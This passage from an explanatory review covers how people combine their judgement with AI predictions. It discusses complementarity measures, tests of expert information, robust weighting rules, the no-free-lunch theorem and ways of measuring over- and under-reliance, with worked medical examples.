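Whether a better model helps therefore depends on how overlap changes as models improve. Amin and colleagues expect it to stay roughly constant. They assume that models have access to only some of the cues, such as those in written records, and that each new generation uses a larger random sample of these. If a person already knows 30% of the accessible cues, they will know about 30% of any large sample. Overlap would then depend on the field of work, and better models would mainly raise τₐ.

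Amin and colleagues name two ways this can fail. The pool can grow, for instance when a model that used only records gains access to images or a new sensor. People can also change which evidence they attend to, perhaps because the model now covers some of it. The assumption of random sampling is also questionable. Developers may add the best-known predictors first, which are the ones an expert is most likely to have. Overlap would then start high and fall as the model took in more obscure evidence. It would rise instead if a developer improved a model by adding facts that experts already use, as in the move from the first row of the table to the second. Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real work to future research, so they do not yet have evidence of how stable it is.

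### Valuing the information in decisions

Researchers can't list the cues a doctor uses, but they can study the doctor's decisions. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that any information people use must show up as variation in their decisions. It treats those decisions as a signal and measures how much a second signal would add. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) had used the same comparison.

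The method requires past cases with the person's decisions, the model's predictions and the outcomes. The researcher fits one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the person's decisions alone, and another that predicts it from the decisions and the model's predictions together. For each case, the researcher works out the best action according to each fitted model and compares the results of the two actions given the actual outcome. The average difference estimates what the predictions add to the decisions. To estimate what the decisions add to the predictions, the researcher fits the first model to the predictions alone instead. The fitted models have to be calibrated, and the researcher has to check them on cases not used to fit them, or the estimate may reflect chance patterns.

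This quantity differs slightly from the marginal value defined by Amin and colleagues because it starts from what people decided, not what they knew. If a doctor noticed a blood result but gave it no weight, a prediction based on that result counts as adding information. A yes-or-no decision also doesn't show how sure the doctor was. The method therefore measures information that the person's recorded decisions don't reflect, though the person may have had some of it.

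Guo and colleagues tested the measure with 421 people in the United States, who estimated the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa. Each person saw six facts about each of 12 houses. Two of the facts, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, were labelled only as "Feature X" and "Feature Y", so that participants could make little use of them. Participants first guessed alone, then revised their guesses after seeing a model's prediction.

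Each participant saw only one of two models. The first used all six facts, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The second used only the four facts that people could interpret. Their average errors were almost the same, at 14.30% and 14.51% of the price. But by the new measure, the first could lower the error by 4.61 percentage points beyond the best use of people's own guesses, and the second by only 2.00.

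The participants' actual improvements were much closer together. Their average error fell by 6.24 points with the first model and 5.96 with the second, and the 95% intervals overlap. (Both figures are larger than the predicted gains because they start from people's raw guesses, which were far from the best use of what those guesses contained.)

A third of the conditions added an explanation that highlighted the facts that gave the model information missing from people's guesses. With this explanation, the error fell by 6.94 points with the first model and 5.31 with the second. Without the highlighting, the first model reduced the error by 5.96 points with no explanation and 5.88 with a standard one that listed how much each fact had moved the prediction. The second model's average reduction across all conditions was 5.96 points, so its two conditions without highlighting must have averaged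 more than that. The first model's advantage therefore came entirely from the participants who saw the highlights. The experiment supports the view that additional information helps people when something directs them to it, but not that they will find it unaided. Guo and colleagues also built the difference between the models into the design, and they describe the study as a proof of concept.

They also applied the measure to two existing datasets. In the first, they compared radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays with five image models, using blood tests for heart problems as the outcome. Each model provided information that the reports lacked, and vice versa. The second dataset came from an earlier study in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or fake. The model's predictions contained about 65% of the value of all the available information, and people's unaided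 judgements about 15%. After people had seen the predictions, their judgements contained about 30%. Some of the value was lost as people formed their final answers, and no later correction of those answers could recover it.

### Testing whether experts know something the model does not

A simpler question is whether an expert has any information that a model lacks. We can't answer it by comparing their accuracy. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an outcome is the sum of two factors and some noise. A model is given only the first factor and uses it perfectly. An expert sees both factors but records only whether each is positive or negative, and does so inconsistently. The expert can be much less accurate than the model and still be the only source of information about the second factor.

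One test of whether an expert uses information beyond the recorded facts looks for pairs of cases where those facts are the same. No algorithm that uses only those facts can distinguish the two cases in a pair. If the expert can't either, swapping the expert's two predictions should make them no less accurate on average. The researcher makes many copies of the data, swaps the predictions within randomly chosen pairs in each copy, and checks whether the expert's real predictions are more accurate than those in nearly all of the copies. For example, suppose one patient in each of 20 pairs is ill, and a doctor says which one. A doctor with no additional information would be right in about 10 pairs, and in 16 or more only 0.6% of the time.

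However, identical cases are rare. *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) studied emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract, whom doctors had to admit or discharge. Doctors can assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which assigns points based on nine facts such as haemoglobin and blood pressure. Sorting 2,893 patients by those nine facts produced 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients.

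Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, use larger groups. They choose a class of models, such as all those a hospital could feasibly use, and call a group of cases algorithmically indistinguishable if, within the group, the predictions of every model in the class have almost no covariance with the outcome. (Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together.) The recorded facts may differ from case to case, but no model in the class can use the differences to predict who is ill. If an expert's judgements still covary with the outcome inside such a group, the expert is adding information that no model in the class captures.

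They also prove a lower bound on how much the expert's judgement reduces the error. If c is the covariance between the expert's judgement and the outcome within a group, a simple regression on that judgement has a mean squared error at least 4c² lower than any model in the class, apart from a small allowance for imperfect grouping. For example, suppose 50 patients in a group of 100 are ill, and an expert labels 35 of the ill patients and 15 of the healthy ones as ill. The covariance is 0.1, so the error should fall by at least 0.04. Giving everyone a 50% probability has a mean squared error of 0.25, and using 70% for the patients the expert labels as ill and 30% for the others reduces it to 0.21.

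### Medical results

Alur, Raghavan and Shah applied the test to 500 chest X-rays, eight models from a public competition and three radiologists. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partly or completely collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well. All eight models gave a positive label for 148 patients (29.6%). Within this group, the labels didn't distinguish ill patients from healthy ones, but the radiologists' judgements were still related to the outcome.

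The published rates imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition and 42 did not. The results for the three radiologists were then:

| | Healthy patients cleared (of 42) | Ill patients missed (of 106) | Share ill among patients cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 | 49% |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 | 59% |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 | 47% |

The radiologists added information, because a negative judgement lowered the probability of the condition from 72% to between 47% and 59%. Whether that information had any value depends on the loss. A negative judgement from any of the radiologists would change the decision if the treatment threshold were 60%, but not if it were 20%. The radiologists also weren't much more accurate than the models in this group. Two of them were each right about 107 patients and one about 97, compared with 106 for the models.

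The radiologists in this study saw only the X-ray, so whatever they added to the models' predictions must have come from reading the image differently. A physician who had also examined the patient might add more. But the study took the majority view of five other radiologists as the correct answer, so some of the radiologists' agreement with it may reflect habits they share. Guo and colleagues avoided this problem by using blood tests. Results were similar for two other conditions, and the sample was too small to tell for another two.

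In the bleeding study, Alur and colleagues had records of 3,617 patients from three hospitals. Physicians admitted 86% of them, but only about 42% of all patients needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days or returned to hospital after being sent home. The physicians' decisions were right for 55% of patients. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right for 60%, but would have missed slightly more cases. The researchers sorted the patients into seven groups within which no small decision tree, a model that classifies each patient using up to three questions in sequence, could improve the prediction much. Physicians' decisions were still correlated with the outcome within these groups.

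However, using those decisions changed the overall error very little. On 724 patients not used for fitting, the mean squared error was 0.1442 without the physicians' decisions and 0.1362 with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. The physicians' decisions added the most in one of the seven groups. A rule that consulted the physician only for that group, and decided the other 86% of cases automatically, would have lowered the share of patients admitted from 77.0% to 53.6% among those who did not need admission. It would have identified 97.4% of the patients who did need admission, below the 99% that clinical guidelines require.

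Decisions and outcomes could also be linked because admitting a patient itself makes an urgent procedure more likely. Physicians would then appear better at foreseeing outcomes than they are. Alur and colleagues think this effect is small, because a different specialist decides on the procedure and because they counted patients who were sent home and came back.

### When each party must be better somewhere

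When the person and the model both have useful information, the person using the prediction may do better than either the person or the model alone, which is called complementarity. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, prove that complementarity is impossible under some conditions and construct examples in which it is achievable. As Amin and colleagues summarise it, complementarity can be achieved when the person has better information about some groups of cases and the model has better information about others.

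This framework treats the combined loss as a weighted average of the person's loss and the model's. An average can't be lower than the smaller of the two numbers, so the combination can beat both only if the weights differ between kinds of case. Suppose half of a doctor's cases are routine and half are unusual. The model is wrong in 5% of routine cases and 15% of unusual ones, and the doctor is wrong in 10% and 8%. Overall, the model's error rate is 10% and the doctor's is 9%. Following the model in routine cases and the doctor in unusual ones gives an error rate of 6.5%. If the doctor were wrong in 16% of unusual cases, the model would be more accurate on both kinds, and no set of weights could beat it.

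The condition applies to averaging losses, but not to every way of combining evidence. In the rare-disease example, the doctor and the model have the same error rates, and neither needs to be better on any identifiable group of people. Their flags are valuable together because the doctor can use Bayes' rule to take both into account. Combining the evidence in this way may help even without groups on which each is better, which the doctor would need if they could only choose between their own judgement and the model's.

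### From available information to better decisions

All these methods measure what an ideal procedure could extract from the two sources. Alur and colleagues describe the 2023 test as only a necessary condition for complementarity, because success also depends on finding a way to use the expertise. For example, a regression that takes the expert's judgement as an input achieves the gain of 4c², but a doctor who receives the prediction and decides alone might gain less, or even do worse by counting shared evidence twice. Finding unused information in a model's predictions also doesn't show that the person could use it if told, as the judgements of fake videos illustrate.

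Failing to find additional information is also only weak evidence that the expert has none. The expert may have it for a few unusual patients, too few to show up in the data, or may have it and not act on it, so that the recorded decisions don't reflect it. A positive result depends on the class of models chosen, because a larger model might extract information from the same record that no small decision tree can.

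Finally, results from past cases give limited guidance on the next one. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that measures of complementarity need known outcomes, so someone with an undecided case can't use them to decide whether to rely on themselves or on the model. At best, a radiologist who would clear a patient flagged by all eight models can learn that about half of the patients they cleared in the same situation were ill. That figure may become inaccurate when the hospital updates a model or begins to see different patients.

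## Combining when the model's accuracy is unknown

The rules given so far for combining a person's judgement with a prediction require knowing how accurate the model is and how its errors relate to the person's. People learn both from past cases with known outcomes, but there may be few or none. For example, a hospital's supplier may have just replaced the model, or a scientist may want forecasts for a kind of experiment that nobody has run yet. The scientist can collect hundreds of predictions in an afternoon, but has to run the experiments to find out how accurate they are.

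A person who doesn't know how accurate the model is can look for safe weights instead of the best ones. A rule for using the prediction is robust if it does at least as well as ignoring the prediction at every level of accuracy the model might have, and better at one or more. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, work out when such a rule exists.

### Building a safe rule

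In their main model, the unknown quantity θ is normally distributed. The person's signal and the model's prediction are each a multiple of θ plus a normally distributed error, and the loss is squared error. H is the best estimate the person can make from their own evidence and A is the model's prediction, both measured as differences from their averages.

Three variances and three covariances then fully describe θ, H and A. Byun and Wilder assume that the person knows all of them except the covariance between the prediction and the truth, Cov(A, θ). The person can learn Var(A) and Cov(A, H) by comparing A with H on many cases, without seeing any outcomes. The assumption that people know their own accuracy is more doubtful, and Byun and Wilder expect dropping it would make a safe gain even harder.

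In the hospital example, the number of emergency patients has an average of 100 and a variance of 100. The manager's estimates have a variance of 50 and an expected squared error of 50. The model's predictions have a variance of 58, and their covariance with the manager's estimates is 20. The manager doesn't know the predictions' covariance with the true number of patients but is sure it is at least 30. So on days when the model predicts 10 more patients than usual, the manager's own estimate is on average 3.4 higher than usual, and the manager believes the true number is on average at least 5.2 higher.

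The safe rule takes three steps:

1. Remove the part of the prediction that the person's own view explains. What remains is the residual, r = A − [Cov(H, A)/Var(H)] × H. The fraction here is 20/50 = 0.4, so when the manager expects 110 patients, the model typically predicts 104. If it predicts 100, the residual is −4.
2. Find the lowest possible covariance between the residual and the truth. This is δ − Cov(H, A), where δ is the lowest value of Cov(A, θ) that the person thinks possible. Here it is 30 − 20 = 10.
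3. Divide that by the variance of the residual, which is 50, to get a cautious weight of 0.2. Add the residual times this weight to the person's estimate: 110 + 0.2 × (−4) = 109.2.

The table compares the expected squared error under this weight with the error under a weight of 0.5, which would be best if the true covariance were 45.

| True covariance of prediction and patient numbers | Ignoring the model | Weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 |
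|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 52 | 62.5 |
| 30 | 50 | 48 | 52.5 |
| 45 | 50 | 42 | 37.5 |
| 60 | 50 | 36 | 22.5 |

The cautious weight gives up much of the gain from a good model, but it reduces the error at every covariance from 30 upwards. At 20, which the manager had ruled out, it increases the error, so the guarantee depends on the manager being right about the worst case.

### When a gain is certain

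Byun and Wilder also give the exact condition for a guaranteed gain. Let γ be the highest covariance between the person's error and the model's that the person thinks possible. A positive weight that is certain to lower the expected loss exists if and only if

γ < δ × Var(H | θ)/Var(H).

The fraction is the share of the variance in the person's estimates that comes from error. For the manager, γ is 5 and the right-hand side is 30 × 0.5 = 15, so the condition holds. Because only one covariance is unknown, the equations in Byun and Wilder's proof reduce the condition to something simpler:

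Cov(H, A) < δ.

Even in the worst case, the prediction has to move with the truth more closely than it moves with the person's own estimate. When it does, an unusually high prediction is a sign that the person's estimate is too low. The manager's guaranteed reduction in squared error is (δ − Cov(H, A))²/Var(r) = 2. (Byun and Wilder's published formula divides by Var(A) instead, because it applies to a simpler rule that adds a fraction of the whole prediction. That rule guarantees a reduction of 1.7.)

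A person's judgement and a model's prediction can agree because both track the truth or because both contain the same mistakes. If their errors are independent or negatively correlated, shared mistakes can't explain the agreement. The condition then holds for any δ above zero, so the person only has to be sure that the model's predictions have some minimum positive relationship with the truth.

If the errors are positively correlated, some of the agreement comes from shared mistakes. The person can then safely give the model weight only if they have stronger grounds for trusting it or are less accurate themselves. A manager who was sure only that the covariance was at least 15 could not safely give the model any positive weight, even if the true figure were 45 and the model could have cut the error by a quarter. In simulations with an error correlation of 0.8, Byun and Wilder's safe rule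 did better than the person alone only when the person's errors were larger than the model's. They describe this as a movement towards automation, because the case for using the model then depends on the person being inaccurate.

This difficulty comes entirely from uncertainty about the model. If the manager knew the covariance, the prediction would be useful at any value other than 20. Below 20, the best weight on the residual is negative, as can happen when two forecasts have closely related errors.

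Byun and Wilder extend the argument to yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to fund an experiment that is worthwhile only if its quality exceeds a threshold. An encouraging prediction can raise the expected quality but lower the chance of exceeding the threshold, because it also narrows the range of likely values. Their rule therefore calculates cautious limits on the probability of success, and changes the person's decision only if the change would be right at those limits. They also show that, for squared error, a safe gain doesn't require normal distributions, provided the prediction always rises with the truth at some minimum rate and the model's average error never rises with the person's.

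### Tests on language models

Byun and Wilder tested how the errors of people and large language models are related. They used 43 survey experiments from Time-Sharing Experiments for the Social Sciences, an academic programme. Other researchers had already collected people's forecasts of the experiments' effects, and Byun and Wilder got forecasts from GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, using several prompts. OpenAI has since released newer models, which may make different errors.

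People's forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.0104, which fell to 0.00524 after a statistical correction for systematic errors. The table shows what the model added to these corrected forecasts.

| Prompt | Model's squared error | Error correlation with people | Combined squared error | Reduction from 0.00524 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0285 | 0.216 | 0.00510 | 2.7% |
| Predict and correct people's errors | 0.0230 | 0.175 | 0.00520 | 0.8% |
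| Use different reasoning from a first attempt | 0.0185 | 0.213 | 0.00519 | 1.0% |
| Deliberately go against typical forecasters | 0.0351 | −0.338 | 0.00490 | 6.5% |

The contrarian prompt's forecasts were the least accurate but the most useful to combine with people's forecasts, as the theory would suggest. But the gain was small, and correcting people's systematic errors helped far more than adding any of the model's forecasts. The sample was also small. If each experiment counts as one observation, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.216 runs from about −0.09 to 0.49.

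The correlations may also not measure what the theory requires. Byun and Wilder's prompts define an error as the difference between the outcome and the forecast. Two cautious forecasters with separate evidence will both tend to guess too low when an effect is unusually large, so their errors by this definition are positively correlated. In the theory, an error is what remains of a forecast after allowing for the forecaster's usual response to the truth, and the two cautious forecasters' errors would be uncorrelated. If the reported correlations use the prompts' definition, the figure of 0.216 doesn't show that the model's errors and people's errors are correlated in the theory's sense.

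Byun and Wilder also report an error correlation of 0.963 between GPT-5 and expert forecasters on 181 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. This figure is hard to trust because the experts' reported mean squared error was 0.514, while answering 50% every time would give 0.25 on questions that resolve as 0 or 1. A prompt asking for deliberately unreasonable forecasts also cut GPT-5's error from 0.451 to 0.216. Both results suggest that some forecasts and outcomes were on different scales or did not match, which could produce a high correlation. Byun and Wilder found that only one of 12 combinations of prompt and dataset turned the correlation negative, but that count includes the ForecastBench results.

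Researchers also used the survey experiments to test whether weights learned on some topics work on others. For experiments on the credibility of sexual misconduct claims, weights from other topics gave a squared error 0.00718 higher than weights from the same topic. That increase is larger than the average error of people's corrected forecasts. Results varied widely by topic, so a good record on one topic is limited evidence about another.

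### The no-free-lunch theorem

The safe rule requires a belief about how closely the model follows the truth. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider what a rule can guarantee without any such belief. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Each case has a yes-or-no answer, and each source gives a calibrated probability that the answer is yes.
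- A fixed rule turns those probabilities into a single yes or no, with no random element and no other information.
- The measure of success is the share of correct answers, so both kinds of mistake cost the same and the threshold is 50%.

Suppose a rule combines sources whose accuracy is unknown, and is never less accurate than the least accurate of them, whatever the population. Peng and colleagues prove that the rule must follow the same source in essentially every case. Averaging the probabilities, taking a majority vote and following the more confident source can each be less accurate than every one of the sources in some population.

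Peng and colleagues build such a population in their proof. A rule that doesn't always follow the doctor must contradict the doctor for some pair of probabilities. They choose patients so that the rule is wrong whenever that pair occurs, then add other patients to keep both sources calibrated. In this population the rule is less accurate than the doctor and no more accurate than the model. They build a second population in the same way for the model, and mix the two. In the mixture, both sources are still calibrated and the rule is less accurate than either.

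For example, one rule is to average the two probabilities and answer "ill" if the average is at least 50%. In each row of this table, the doctor's probability is higher than the model's for half the patients and lower for the other half.

| Probabilities from the two sources | Patients | Ill | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 60 | 60 | 45% |
| 60% and 0% | 40 | 0 | 30% |
| 30% and 0% | 140 | 0 | 15% |

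The doctor is calibrated. Of the 50 patients the doctor gives a 60% chance of being ill, 30 are ill, and of the 100 given a 30% chance, 30 are ill. The same is true of the model. Either one alone would be wrong about 50 of the 240 patients. The average of their two probabilities never reaches 50%, so the rule classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong about the 60 who are ill.

Someone who had seen the outcomes for similar patients could get all of these cases right, because here a patient given 60% by one source and 30% by the other is always ill. Calibration alone doesn't show this, because it describes each source separately.

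The theorem has an exception for complete certainty. A calibrated source is always right when it gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100%, so following it in those cases is safe. A probability of 95% doesn't guarantee this, because the true probability may be far from 95% in the cases where the two sources disagree. Peng and colleagues suggest that one side could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious errors, which resembles Meehl's rule for the broken leg.

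The result also depends on how we measure success. The average of the probabilities never has a higher mean squared error than the worst source. For the 240 patients in the table, the average has a mean squared error of 0.104, compared with 0.138 for the doctor alone or the model alone. However, the average gives more wrong answers when we convert it to a yes or no.

Peng and colleagues identify two kinds of knowledge that allow better guarantees. The first is knowing that the sources are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem relies on this to show that a majority of independent voters is more accurate than any single voter if each is right more often than not. There is usually no way to be sure that a person and a model are independent, however. The second is data on how the sources and the outcomes behave together. Byun and Wilder's minimum covariance is a weaker form of this and may be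 enough when the loss is squared error.

### Learning from incomplete outcomes

Data on the person's judgements, the model's predictions and the outcomes can be hard to collect in ordinary work because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the outcome. For example, a doctor who decides against a biopsy may never find out whether the patient has the disease.

Suppose a doctor follows a model completely and biopsies only the 100 patients it flags out of 1,000. If 30 of them have the disease, the doctor learns how often a flag is right, but not whether the model missed two or fifty ill patients among the other 900. A doctor who also biopsies the patients they themselves suspect have the disease will find some of the model's misses, but not those among patients neither the doctor nor the model flagged.

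De Véricourt and Gurkan (2022) analyse this problem mathematically in *Is your machine better than you?* In their model, a person supervises a machine over a long series of decisions and learns whether the machine was right only if they choose to act. The person starts with some degree of belief that the machine is better than they are and revises it by Bayes' rule (set out in the published appendix). They try to make the best choice in each case and do not act merely to test the machine. Their belief affects when they override the machine, which in turn affects which outcomes they see.

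Learning can fail in two ways. Under some conditions, the person hesitates forever, regularly overriding the machine but never ignoring it completely. The person may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. Repeated overriding therefore doesn't prove algorithm aversion, an inherent mistrust of machines, according to *Machines can make better decisions than humans*, an article from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work. These results assume an idealised person who updates their beliefs correctly, so they show that missing outcomes can prevent learning, but not how often this happens in practice.

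### Physicians with a wrong classifier

People may not use outcomes to correct a model even when they can see them. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) ran two online experiments with 223 people who reported working as doctors. Each participant saw 60 fictitious patients with a fictitious disease and decided whether to give each one a new drug. The researchers told participants that an AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, participants learned whether that patient had recovered.

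The labels were wrong, because the drug had the same effect on both groups. In the first experiment it raised the chance of recovery from 20% to 70%, and in the second it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues took the true difference in recovery rates with and without the drug, in percentage points, as the correct answer.

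| | First experiment, "highly sensitive" | First experiment, "less sensitive" | Second experiment, "highly sensitive" | Second experiment, "less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Patients treated | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
| Average effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

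In both experiments, the physicians treated far more of the patients labelled highly sensitive and thought the drug worked better for them. The first experiment also asked for the physicians' opinions, and neither their attitudes to AI nor their ratings of this system's reliability significantly affected how often they gave the drug. An earlier study by Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in members of the public.

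The first experiment is weaker evidence of poor learning than it may seem, because each physician saw only limited evidence against the labels. On average, they treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In groups that small, the observed recovery rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance. Suppose a physician began 90% sure that the labels were right and expected that, if they were, 80% of treated patients with the first label and 60% of those with the second would recover. After seeing a 70% recovery rate in both groups, a physician who applied Bayes' rule perfectly would still be about 75% sure. The physicians also chose to treat nearly all the patients with the first label, so each saw only about three of them go untreated.

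The second experiment is harder to explain in this way. The average physician saw about 25 patients who did not take the drug, and roughly 70% of them recovered, the same rate as among those who took it. A physician who compared the two rates would have had good reason to doubt that the drug did much. Yet the average ratings were 67.6 and 47.2, when the correct answer was zero.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the labels may have been reasonable. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these physicians whether the system had passed any tests. Vinas and colleagues think the physicians would probably have given the outcomes more weight if the instructions had described the system as experimental, but they didn't test this. No group in either experiment saw correct labels, so the results can't show how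 well physicians distinguish a good classifier from a bad one.

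## Measuring how well a person uses a prediction

A researcher who claims that doctors rely too much on a model needs a standard for the right amount of reliance. By the most common standard, people rely on a model appropriately if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. *From Text to Trust* (2025), for example, defines over-reliance as the share of the model's wrong answers that people also gave, and under-reliance as the share of its right answers that people did not give. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 used measures of this kind.

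### The trouble with judging by outcomes

When people decide whether to follow a model, they don't yet know whether it is right. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, give the example of two loan applications with identical details. A model predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. By the common standard, which judges reliance by whether the model turned out to be right, the loan officer should have followed the model for one borrower and rejected it for the other, although nothing distinguished them. Fok and Weld propose judging the strategy instead, so that reliance is appropriate if the person follows the model whenever it can be expected to do better than they would.

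Suppose a doctor and a model disagree about 100 patients. Each answers only "ill" or "not ill", so exactly one of them is right about each patient. The model is right about 80% of the 60 patients with complete medical records, and about 30% of the 40 with incomplete records. The doctor knows these rates but has no other way to tell which of them is right about a given patient, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. The doctor should therefore follow the model for the 60 patients and their own judgement for the other 40, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 right answers.

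This doctor both over-relies and under-relies on the model by the common standard. The doctor follows the model for 12 of the 40 patients it gets wrong (30%) and rejects it for 12 of the 60 it gets right (20%). But no other way of choosing between the two answers would do better on average, so neither rate is evidence of a mistake.

The common standard can also make over-reliance look like under-reliance. Guo and colleagues' 2024 paper on measuring reliance describes studies in which people with a model did better than people alone but worse than the model alone. This suggests that they used the model too little, but most of their errors came from accepting its wrong answers, which counts as over-reliance.

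The same thing can happen with our 100 patients. Suppose another doctor follows the model for 60 of them, chosen at random, and is right about 52 of the 100. For a further 100 patients, the doctor and the model agree, and both are wrong about 20. Over all 200 patients, the doctor with the model is right about 132, compared with 120 for the doctor alone and 140 for the model alone. The common standard classes 44 of the doctor's 68 errors as over-reliance, although always following the model would have led to only 60 errors.

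Of those 44 errors, 20 are cases in which the doctor would have been wrong without the model too. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore excludes cases where the person's first answer matches the model's, because they don't reveal whether the person relied on it. It uses two other measures. Of the experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review, 10 used the first and 9 used the second:

- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases where the person's first answer was wrong and the model was right. It is the share in which the person switched to the model's answer.
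- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases where the person's first answer was right and the model was wrong. It is the share in which the person kept their answer.

These measures solve the problem with measuring agreement, but they still depend on outcomes. The doctor who gets 76 answers right scores 80% on relative AI reliance and 70% on relative self-reliance. To score 100% on both, the doctor would have to know which patients were ill.

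### The baseline, the benchmark and two kinds of loss

Guo and colleagues instead compare people with the best performance they could have expected from the same information. They define the reliance level as how often a person follows the model among the cases where the two disagree, and they place the person's score between two reference points:

- The **baseline** is the score from always following the better source. In the example, always following the model gets 60 right and always following the doctor gets 40, so the baseline is 60.
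- The **benchmark** is the expected score of an ideal decision-maker who chooses the better source case by case. Here it is 76, at a reliance level of 60%.

A person over-relies if their reliance level is above the ideal decision-maker's and under-relies if it is below. Guo and colleagues calculate the best possible score at the person's reliance level, which comes from following the model in the cases where its advantage is greatest. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the reliance loss. The gap between this score and the person's actual score is the discrimination loss, which comes from following the model in the wrong cases.

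The table applies this to five doctors who use the model in different ways.

| Patients for whom the doctor follows the model | Right answers | Best possible at that reliance level | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 with complete records | 76 | 76 | 0 | 0 |
| A random 60 | 52 | 76 | 0 | 24 |
| The 60 with complete records and 30 others | 64 | 64 | 12 | 0 |
| A random 90 | 58 | 64 | 12 | 6 |
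| All 100 | 60 | 60 | 16 | 0 |

A doctor who follows the model for a random 60 patients has the right reliance level but would get more answers right by always following it. Telling this doctor to trust the model more or less in general wouldn't address the problem, which is that the doctor can't tell which patients the model is right about. The doctor who follows the model for 90 patients ranks them perfectly but follows it for too many.

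As the last row shows, a doctor who always follows the model has no discrimination loss, but only because they never decide which patients to follow it for. A low discrimination loss is therefore evidence of skill only if the person follows the model for some patients and not others.

Accuracy alone can't distinguish these problems. A doctor who followed the model for only 40 of the patients with complete records would get 64 right, the same as the doctor who followed it for 90. *AI Reliance & Decision Quality* similarly argues that two attempts to improve decisions can look equally effective even when one leads people to override the model more often and the other less often.

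Measuring losses in score also shows when a wrong reliance level hardly matters. Suppose the model were right about 49% of the patients with incomplete records. Always following it would then give 67.6 right answers on average, and the ideal choice would give 68.4. A doctor who always followed the model would have a reliance level 40 percentage points too high but would lose only 0.8 right answers on average.

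To compare experiments, Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline, which is 16 right answers in the original example. The doctor who follows the model for 60 patients chosen at random has a discrimination loss of 150%. A total loss above 100% means the person did worse than the baseline. This ratio can mislead when the gap is small. In the 49% example, the gap is only 0.8 of a right answer, so losing that much is a loss of 100%.

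### Estimating the benchmark

Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with an imagined experiment in which 200 people each judge 20 defendants, first alone and then with a model's prediction. The 4,000 pairs of answers are enough to calculate the baseline, the reliance levels and the participants' scores. The benchmark is harder to calculate because it depends on how likely each source is to be right in each kind of case, which is difficult to estimate when a text or a defendant's profile is unlike any other in the data.

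They calculate an upper and a lower estimate. The upper estimate treats the recorded cases as if they were the whole population. If every case is unique, the ideal decision-maker then knows every outcome. In the example with 100 patients, the benchmark would rise from 76 to 100, and the discrimination loss of the doctor who follows the model for a random 60 patients would rise from 24 to 48. The upper estimate therefore brings back the problem of judging people by outcomes. For the lower estimate, they sort similar cases into groups, find which source is better in each group and check the result on other cases.

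### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to three published experiments. They used the upper estimate for the main results, then repeated the analysis with grouped cases and reached the same conclusions. They showed the scores in charts and described the differences in words, so it is easier to tell which loss was larger than exactly how large either was.

In the first experiment, by Lai and Tan (2019), participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive. Guo and colleagues analysed the five conditions in which participants saw the model's answer, either alone or with extra information such as highlighted words, similar reviews or the model's overall accuracy. In every condition, participants scored lower than they would have by always following the model. They followed it too rarely to have matched that score, even with the best possible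 choice of when to follow it.

However, the benchmark was only slightly above the baseline. People's own judgements added so little that even an ideal decision-maker could hardly have done better than the model alone, so the experiment was a poor test of complementarity. Participants who saw the model's accuracy had about the same reliance loss as those who saw highlighted words, but a smaller discrimination loss. The accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it may have helped by giving participants a number to compare with their own certainty about each review.

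Bansal and colleagues (2021) used a model about as accurate as their participants. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the part of this experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test, with or without various explanations of the model's answers. People with the model did better than either people or the model alone. Explanations did not significantly improve their performance further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people over-rely on the model, because they had improved people's decisions when the model was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

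The reanalysis confirmed that people followed the model too often, but this accounted for very little of the loss. Most of the loss was discrimination loss, and people achieved only a small part of the possible gain over the baseline. This suggests that lowering people's general trust in the model would do little good. Guo and colleagues propose designing explanations that help people recognise which questions the model is likely to get wrong.

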